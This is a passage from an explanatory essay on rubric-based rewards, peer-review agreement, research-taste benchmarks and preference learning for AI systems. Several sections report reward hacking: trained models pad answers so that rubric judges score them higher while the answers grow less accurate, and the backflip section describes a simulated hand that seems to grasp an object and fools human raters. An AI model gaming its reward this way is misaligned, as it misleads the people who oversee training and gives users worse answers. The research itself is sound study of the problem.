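| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Plasma increases more than red cells (with nothing about dilution) |
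| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy (from which the judge infers the rest) |
| Accepting something related but less exact | 29.4% | The blood changes during pregnancy |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The model gained credit in a simple way, by writing more and more text that came close to meeting a criterion, which the judge accepted as meeting it.

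### When a better judge still rewards worse answers

Better judges reduce these errors, but they can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on 500 medical questions by having a panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 questions without a tie, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when it used the rubric and the untrained model's answer when it didn't.

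The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

After training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It covered more of what the rubric listed but also contained more padding and more false statements. All three judges gave the trained model lower overall ratings.

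"Rubric-free" is a slightly misleading name, because these judges also had written criteria. Their instructions described the five qualities in the table. The judges had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges instructed to value thoroughness might have preferred the trained model. The experiment therefore compares a detailed list written for each question with a short general description of a good answer. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so the three AI judges may also share a bias against long answers that people would not have.

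The reversal was weaker elsewhere. In science, with the strong judge, the overall rating fell by only 0.31 points, although the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one. On HealthBench questions, the medical model's overall rating fell by 0.24. The study is also limited because its four main runs used one small model, with a single run for each combination of subject and judge.

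### Rewarding what an answer includes

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Over half of that was for specific statements, and the rest was for lists, topics, safety warnings, and style or formatting. Criteria that required the answer to be correct or to leave something out carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

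A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be false, misleading or irrelevant. The criterion "contains no false statements" covers every false statement, but the judge has to check every claim in the answer to apply it. The judge only has to find the word "dehydration" to check whether an answer mentions it.

The rubrics in these experiments came from RubricHub, a collection written largely by language models, and some of them are plainly bad. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A sentence or two would answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria, including using the exact phrase "ligament laxity", adding a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and giving a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two other criteria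 require a focused, brief answer. If all 16 counted equally, a long answer could fail both and still score 14 out of 16.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the answers to each question during training. Answers that met more of the "include" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the proportion of false claims was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met, so the longer answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims. The study didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, which would have tested the explanation directly.

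### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the scores on separate criteria. It scores medical answers on *coverage*, meaning HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, and on *appropriateness*, meaning broader criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating clearly that a patient needs emergency care. Training with the ordinary weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

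The researchers could see the bad incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and had the judge used in training score them again from 0 to 100. Naming a rubric item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the score by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording alone changed the score by about a point, so the last two effects were too small to distinguish from noise.

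Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the fever example, one group might hold the emergency advice and the signs of dehydration, with a weight of 7, and the other the thermometer and the fluids, with a weight of 3. Answer B, which misses the emergency advice, now scores 0.3 instead of 0.5. But Answer A scores 0 because it completes neither group, so the answer with the emergency advice now scores lower than the one without it. Grouping helps if the model's answers at least sometimes meet every criterion in the important group and training can reinforce those answers.

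ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, which names a fault such as delaying urgent care. An answer with that fault fails the whole group, whatever else it contains. The table compares ProRubric with simpler changes, with each result averaged over three training runs.

| Reward used in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
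|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so part of the damage came from adding up separate scores. Shorter answers and heavier weights for the critical criteria did not help. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric and is much easier to set up. Putting all the criteria into a single group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage. With a single group, all eight answers to a question received the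 same score in about two-thirds of cases, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The groups' scores are still added together, so writing more still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point did more to preserve appropriateness. At the strongest penalty setting, with the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness was 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 because the model had learned so little.

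The results also depend on the subject. On a general measure of appropriateness, training with the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in open-ended dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, regrouping the criteria word for word recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered as well as the adding up of their scores. It isn't certain that the science answers got worse. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers in 90% of the pairs it could decide, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%.

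DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the groups for ProRubric and also produced the scores in the table. Using another model to write the groups changed appropriateness by less than two points. On medical answers that physicians had already marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric never changes, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns the same reward every time. Yang and colleagues tried to make such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This requires no extra calls to the judge.

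Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, also scored answers to questions from outside the training data. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training.

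| Model | Subject | All criteria | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

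Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Dropout left the peak about the same in medicine and raised it only slightly in science, so a developer able to run the stronger judge might do nearly as well by stopping early. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than dropping none, perhaps because the rest covered too little of what makes an answer good.

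Random dropping works less well when criteria repeat one another. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping groups of similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Gains of that size are hard to distinguish from chance because most settings had a single run. Ordinary dropout had two runs in only one case, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 and 23.1 in medicine, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains in science at the two larger model sizes are more convincing because most are bigger. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below ordinary training, possibly because it concentrated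 the reward on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

### Revising the rubric during training

Developers can also rewrite the rubric as the model changes. Once nearly every answer meets a criterion, it no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and the model may have developed faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues describe several systems that update their rubrics. OnlineRubrics compares the current model's answers with those of a reference model and writes new criteria from the differences. DR Tulu, which trains models to write research reports, adds criteria for newly found knowledge and penalties for new forms of reward hacking, and removes criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. AMARIS keeps a record of the faults it has diagnosed so that it doesn't have to rediscover them.

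These systems build in the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed in people. Chen and colleagues give no figures for how much the revisions improve the answers. The criteria penalise a new trick only after the model being trained has begun to use it, and only if the model writing the criteria flags it as a fault.

Chen and colleagues cite a test with 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which AI judges were about 27% more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. The models' rubrics concentrated on surface features such as format and length, and tended to neglect whether a task was feasible or an answer safe. In another experiment, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. A system that keeps adding such criteria could make the reward worse.

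### A limit of language, or of short lists added up?

Much of the damage in these experiments comes from judging each criterion on a list separately and adding up the results, because other uses of written criteria avoided some of it. The physicians' criteria that exposed the buried advice were also written in words, as were the instructions to the rubric-free judges. In medicine, the same criteria did less harm when the judge considered them together than when a program added up separate verdicts.

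Models can also use a written rubric well when they can read it. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model each medical question together with its rubric, and its answers scored 0.75 with the panel. The model trained under the weak judge, which never saw the rubrics, peaked at 0.38. The untrained model could learn from the text what the rubric's author wanted, but much of that information was lost when training reduced the text to a score. Showing the model a rubric would not have fixed the rubric's omissions, though, and a user with a new question rarely has a rubric for it.

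The same kind of criteria did no such harm when used to select training examples. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one model learned by imitating answers that had each been rated the best of six using a rubric. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. It did worse on some tests with answer keys, and the quality of the answers it copied may explain part of its success. Still, choosing the best of six answers exploits a rubric's flaws much less than training a model for hundreds of steps to raise its rubric scores.

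Chen and colleagues recount a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true standard that has no correlation with the list's scores. The proof is about using one list for every possible task, so a rubric written for a single question can avoid this problem. The problem is also not specific to language, since a fixed set of numerical measurements would have the same weakness.

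They also cite a study of legal work in which rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the true ranking of the answers, while pairwise comparisons reached 0.91. The lawyers could evidently see differences in quality that the criteria had missed. The two figures don't show whether a longer or better rubric could have captured those differences or whether they depend on tacit knowledge that no rubric would capture.

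In the most direct test, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added the missing requirement to every medical rubric as one more written criterion. The answer had to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage did not fall in either case.

However, the training judge applied the new criterion badly. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified about half of a sample of those failures as unjustified. Although the criterion was about relevance, the judge used it mainly to limit length. Padding an answer with terms from the rubric raised the failure rate to 82%, while deleting its key sentence raised it only to 57%.

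## Can the quality of research be judged by a written standard?

Scientists have scored one another's work against written criteria for decades. Journals and conferences typically give reviewers a form for rating how sound, original, clear and important a paper is, and for recommending whether to accept it. Qualified reviewers often reach different verdicts on the same paper, so the form doesn't convey a single standard. Better wording would remove only some of the causes of their disagreement.

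### How often reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (2010), by Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel, combined 48 studies of agreement between journal reviewers. The average kappa was 0.17, which means that two reviewers who would agree on half the manuscripts by chance actually agree on about 58%.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

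Those two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 24 of the same 100 papers, and 12 papers are on both lists. The committees then disagree on 24 papers, and each has rejected half of what the other accepted. Two committees that each picked 24 papers at random would disagree on about 36, so the real committees agreed only somewhat more than they would by chance (kappa is about 0.34).

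In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, report that reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among the accepted papers, but did among the rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

Low agreement shows that a single reviewer's verdict is a poor measure of a paper. It doesn't show that reviewers have no standard in common. In the 48 studies, two reviewers' scores correlated at about 0.34 on average. If each score is a shared opinion plus an independent error, and r is the correlation between two reviewers, then for two panels of k reviewers

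correlation between the panels' averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.34, this gives 0.61 for panels of three and 0.84 for panels of ten. Large panels could therefore agree closely about papers on which two individual reviewers would disagree. The panels could also agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement wouldn't show that the form had conveyed the standard.

However, reviewers may disagree because some care more about novelty and others about rigour, as Kuhn's scientists weighed simplicity against accuracy. The average score from many such reviewers is stable, but it only reflects how many of each kind were on the panel. Kappa doesn't distinguish these different priorities from independent errors, so researchers have to ask reviewers why they disagree.

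### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton recorded such reasons in *TASTE* (August 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They studied *research taste*, the ability to tell which untested research ideas are worth pursuing. The ideas were in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals of about 280 words each, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers judged each set of three proposals, drawn from a group of ten with six months to four years of experience in the field.

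The scoring sheet asked for an overall score on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | An idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher |
| 4 | An idea from a research fellow on a good day |
| 3 | An idea that a research fellow might pitch over lunch |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person |
| 1 | A typical language-model idea |

The researchers also scored the general direction and the approach separately, ranked the three proposals with ties allowed, wrote comments and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The instructions on the sheet were to penalise ideas that a well-known paper already covered, to overlook fixable details such as the choice of model, and not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question.

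The sheet gives some criteria, but its scale relies on comparison with the ideas research fellows pitch over lunch, so it helps only someone who has heard such pitches.

Each researcher had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals alone, then 60 minutes to discuss them with a partner and revise the scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation, so agreement would not rise just because partners had persuaded each other. The table shows how often the preferences matched for proposals that answered the same question, where guessing would give 50%.

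| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and strong confidence. Discussion alone did not raise it, and strong confidence before discussion gave only 59%. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation seems to have done more than pool two opinions. The kappas for 53% and 68% agreement are 0.06 and 0.36. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

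A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 32% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one of them didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems without any new criterion.

In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work outside its original setting. An experiment might settle those differences, but more exact wording can't.

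A more exact scoring sheet could have settled perhaps a quarter of the disagreements. In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and in 5% they disagreed about how well a proposal answered the question. Even in those cases, the sheet's author would have had to side with one researcher over another. The remaining 19% had other causes.

### What filtering for agreement does to the test

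To turn these judgements into a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals.

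Most of the 92 proposal pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. The proposal with the higher score was the correct answer in 77% of the 85 proposal pairs without a tie. In a summary, they add that agreement was 83% on the 50 proposal pairs where one other researcher had scored both.

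The 77% describes clear-cut cases, because the filter removed the close calls, which take up most of a selection committee's time. A test needs some filter like this, because a model can't show good judgement against an answer key that is half noise. But Baig and colleagues justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data, so 77% may be a little optimistic. The figure also depends on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten. When they dropped pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

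Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 correct answers, so the test largely measures agreement with those two people's taste, although other researchers usually shared it.

An attempt without confidence ratings or discussion shows why the filtering was worthwhile. Researchers compared proposals by people with proposals by the AI system and preferred each kind about half the time. But they also agreed with one another only about half the time. With labels that noisy, the two kinds could have tied even if one had been clearly better.

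### How models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. The margin of error on each score is about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would also have scored about 60% on average.

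Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is better evidence that it was not just guessing. When it rated one proposal at a time, its score also rose, from 46% to 58%. However, both results come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent.

The gap between models and people is also uncertain. The people had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models worked alone. Four proposals also appear ten times each in the test, and on the 52 pairs without them, people score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 8.

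In the main test, the models received the same scoring sheet as the researchers. Baig and colleagues also tried leaving out the sheet, and adding records of how the researchers had judged proposals for other questions.

| Model | Neither | Scoring sheet | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
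| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average | 47% | 55% | 51% | 55% |

The sheet raised the average by about seven points, so its words conveyed some useful information. Adding examples to the sheet did not raise the average further, as two models improved and three got worse. Their explanations suggest this was because the models often built a profile of the reviewer, such as which techniques that person liked, instead of working out what made a proposal good.

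The examples may also have been poor teaching material. They included medium-confidence judgements, which other researchers agreed with less than half the time.

Models did especially badly on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on pairs from different questions but only 31% on pairs from the same one. In 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs, the models based their choice mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. The sheet's instructions were not to focus on this. Developers train models to answer the request they are given, and one line in a long set of instructions may not be enough to override that training.

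Hiding the question from five leading models raised their accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs per model. This worked better than the written instruction to disregard the question.

Baig and colleagues also asked models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. For five leading models, importance ratings correlated strongly with the models' own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but barely with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but barely with the models' own. The models could apparently detect a quality that the researchers valued but gave it little weight in their own choices. This pattern comes from an after-the-fact analysis of a small dataset, but it suggests scoring each quality separately and fitting the weights to human choices, much as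 Dawes did for admissions.

### Asking only whether the method is sound

A narrower question should be easier to put into words. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis, leaving aside whether the result would matter. They took papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness and whose scores were not middling. A language model then extracted each paper's plan without the results, which gave 1,099 proposals, 641 labelled sound and 458 unsound.

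Twelve models judged the proposals under standard instructions to give a structured assessment and under strict instructions to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Instructions | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

On average, the stricter wording changed the models' threshold for accepting proposals without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate, while GPT-5.4, the best model under the standard instructions, rejected every proposal.

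The models do respond to obvious faults. When the researchers took 100 sound proposals and gave them experiments that didn't fit their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was worse at detecting the subtler faults in real papers.

One problem with these labels is that the conference reviewers had seen the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts called unsound.

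The percentages in the paper imply that the experts agreed with the conference labels on about 80% of the 327 proposals, a kappa of roughly 0.53. Agreement is much lower in ordinary peer review, partly because Ho and colleagues had removed the papers that divided their reviewers. The result suggests that people can apply a narrow criterion fairly consistently to clear cases, even when they see only a plan. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study could not measure how well the experts agreed with one another.

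### Comparing models with what researchers chose to do

Researchers' actual choices offer a reference for judging research without a written standard. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models a project's goal and results, along with two ideas for what to do next. One idea was suggested in the project's own paper, and the other came from a similar paper. There were 80 pairs from 19 papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

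The models picked the authors' idea in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, and the other idea in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%. For the remaining pairs, their answer changed with the order. In a small pilot with ten people, 61.1% of the choices matched the authors'. The people saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%, whereas a model that guessed would match in both orders only 25% of the time.

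Trehan and Chopra are right not to treat the authors' choices as correct. Authors may suggest work that suits their own skills or equipment. The authors' idea was also closer in wording to the project description in 80% of the pairs, so a program that only compared wording would have matched the authors' choices more often than any of the models did. A high score on this test therefore wouldn't necessarily show taste.

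*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can come up with good ideas, which is a different skill from judging them. The models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. In the literature they cited, the proposals matched the papers about 26% as closely as the papers matched one another, and in their ideas, 18% as closely. The proposals were closer to the human papers on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches.

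Matching other people's work is a questionable measure of taste, since an excellent idea that nobody else had would score nothing. But blinded expert reviewers gave their lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, so most of those were probably weak rather than overlooked. The AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Several of the models were small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

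### Agents that could name their own faults

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on complete research projects. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge the results.

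The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. The original authors thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, but rejected both finished papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents were told to get their drafts reviewed, partly by a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. Over fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews named many of the same faults as the human experts.

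| Fault | Human expert | Agent's own review |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test cases | The main traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the test as easy as possible |
| Conclusion too broad | A few failed signals don't prove that no signal works | Six failed statistics don't prove that there is no advantage |
| Writing | So dense and hedged that the findings were hard to see | A long, hedged passage argued with imaginary reviewers |

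The model could therefore state the relevant criticisms but had difficulty deciding what to do about them. The reviews listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When a criticism undermined the whole design, they narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of starting again. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

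The agents also didn't follow all the rules that were easy to check. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Tacit standards can't explain that failure. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions over several days of work.

It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. GPT-5.4 would also have looked accurate if judged only on the unsound proposals in *SoundnessBench*. Kirgis and colleagues would need to test the reviewer on good papers too.

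The study covers only two papers. The experts knew they were reading an AI system's work, and may have preferred their own approach. Three were also co-authors of the study. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results, and software faults repeatedly wiped part of their working memory. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions, failed in similar ways, although it used its whole budget in about two days. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research.

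### The same model with a target it could measure

Opus 4.8 did much better when it could measure its progress. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

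The score came from three to five existing tests of the behaviour. For each test, the program calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't make up for failing one test by doing well on the others, as a model can with the weighted sum in most rubrics. A separate check disqualified any method that made the small model noticeably less capable.

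For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. When the agents worked with only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so even measurable targets were a poor guide unless the agents had several.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no clear difference.

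These targets still relied partly on words. In some tests, an AI judge scored free-form answers, but it did so by answering a narrow question, such as whether a given source supports a claim. People had already done the hardest part of the specification by deciding which behaviours were worth reducing and building tests for them. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

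### Why the results differ

Some studies found that AI judges can assess research reasonably well. *MLR-Bench* (2025) set AI agents 201 open-ended research tasks drawn from machine-learning workshops and had an AI judge score the results with a rubric. The judge's scores differed from human experts' scores about as much as the experts' scores differed from one another.

The judge in *MLR-Bench* could read finished papers, some of which had serious faults, including invented experimental results. Such faults are easier to agree on than the promise of an untested idea. Matching the level of agreement between experts is also easier if the experts agree only weakly. Two judges who give nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 will give similar scores even if they never agree on which of two papers is better. *TASTE* tests a harder skill, putting two proposals in the right order.

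Goel and colleagues' success with research plans depended instead on a fixed research goal. Each rubric covered a single goal, and the experts compared plans for the same goal, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth pursuing. When the researchers in *TASTE* argued over importance and novelty, they mostly disagreed about whether goals were worth pursuing. Even with the goal fixed, the trained model's plans lost on feasibility, which depends on what happens when somebody carries out the plan.

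Written criteria seem to work best for checking whether a plan covers what a known goal requires, or whether an experiment has an obvious flaw. They work less well for choosing between goals, partly because researchers want different things and partly because they expect different results.

Expert agreement can't settle the second of these problems, because experts can all expect the wrong result. Reviewers in an earlier study rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both groups, spending over 100 hours on each. After the projects were complete, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas, and the model's ideas lost their lead.

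## Can a standard be learned from examples and outcomes instead of words?

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human choices, without being told how to move. For each choice, a person watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that the choices took less than an hour of human time.

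This work by Christiano and colleagues is the best-known early demonstration that people can train a behaviour without fully describing it. They cite a long line of earlier work on learning from preferences, and claim only to have extended it to much more complex behaviour. The person choosing between clips still had a goal in words, even if it was just "a backflip", and on other tasks hired contractors received a description of one or two sentences. For a simulated robot called Ant, the instruction to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright" apparently made the human choices more useful than choices computed from the task's real score.

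A reward for a backflip can also be written by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing one, which multiplied a term for rolling backwards by a factor that increased with height. It produced a backflip, but they thought the flip looked much less elegant than the one trained on human choices.

### What a preference model learns

A *preference model* is a reward model fitted to comparisons. In the backflip experiment, the model scored each moment of a clip, added up the scores and compared two clips' totals using the Bradley-Terry formula. People judged only whole clips, so the model had to infer from many comparisons which moments mattered. If people usually preferred clips with the robot upside down in mid-air, the model learned to score those moments higher. The robot then trained on these scores, and its new attempts supplied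 clips for the next comparisons.

The model can score any clip, but the score doesn't explain what makes a backflip good. To learn whether height matters more than a clean landing, a developer has to alter clips and see how the score changes. That works only for features the developer thinks of testing.

The scores are also reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Asking for new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

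A system trained on comparisons also learns the judge's mistakes. In the same project, people misjudged the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object because they couldn't see depth well in the picture. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to help them judge depth, without needing a better definition of grasping.

### Learning from where ideas were published

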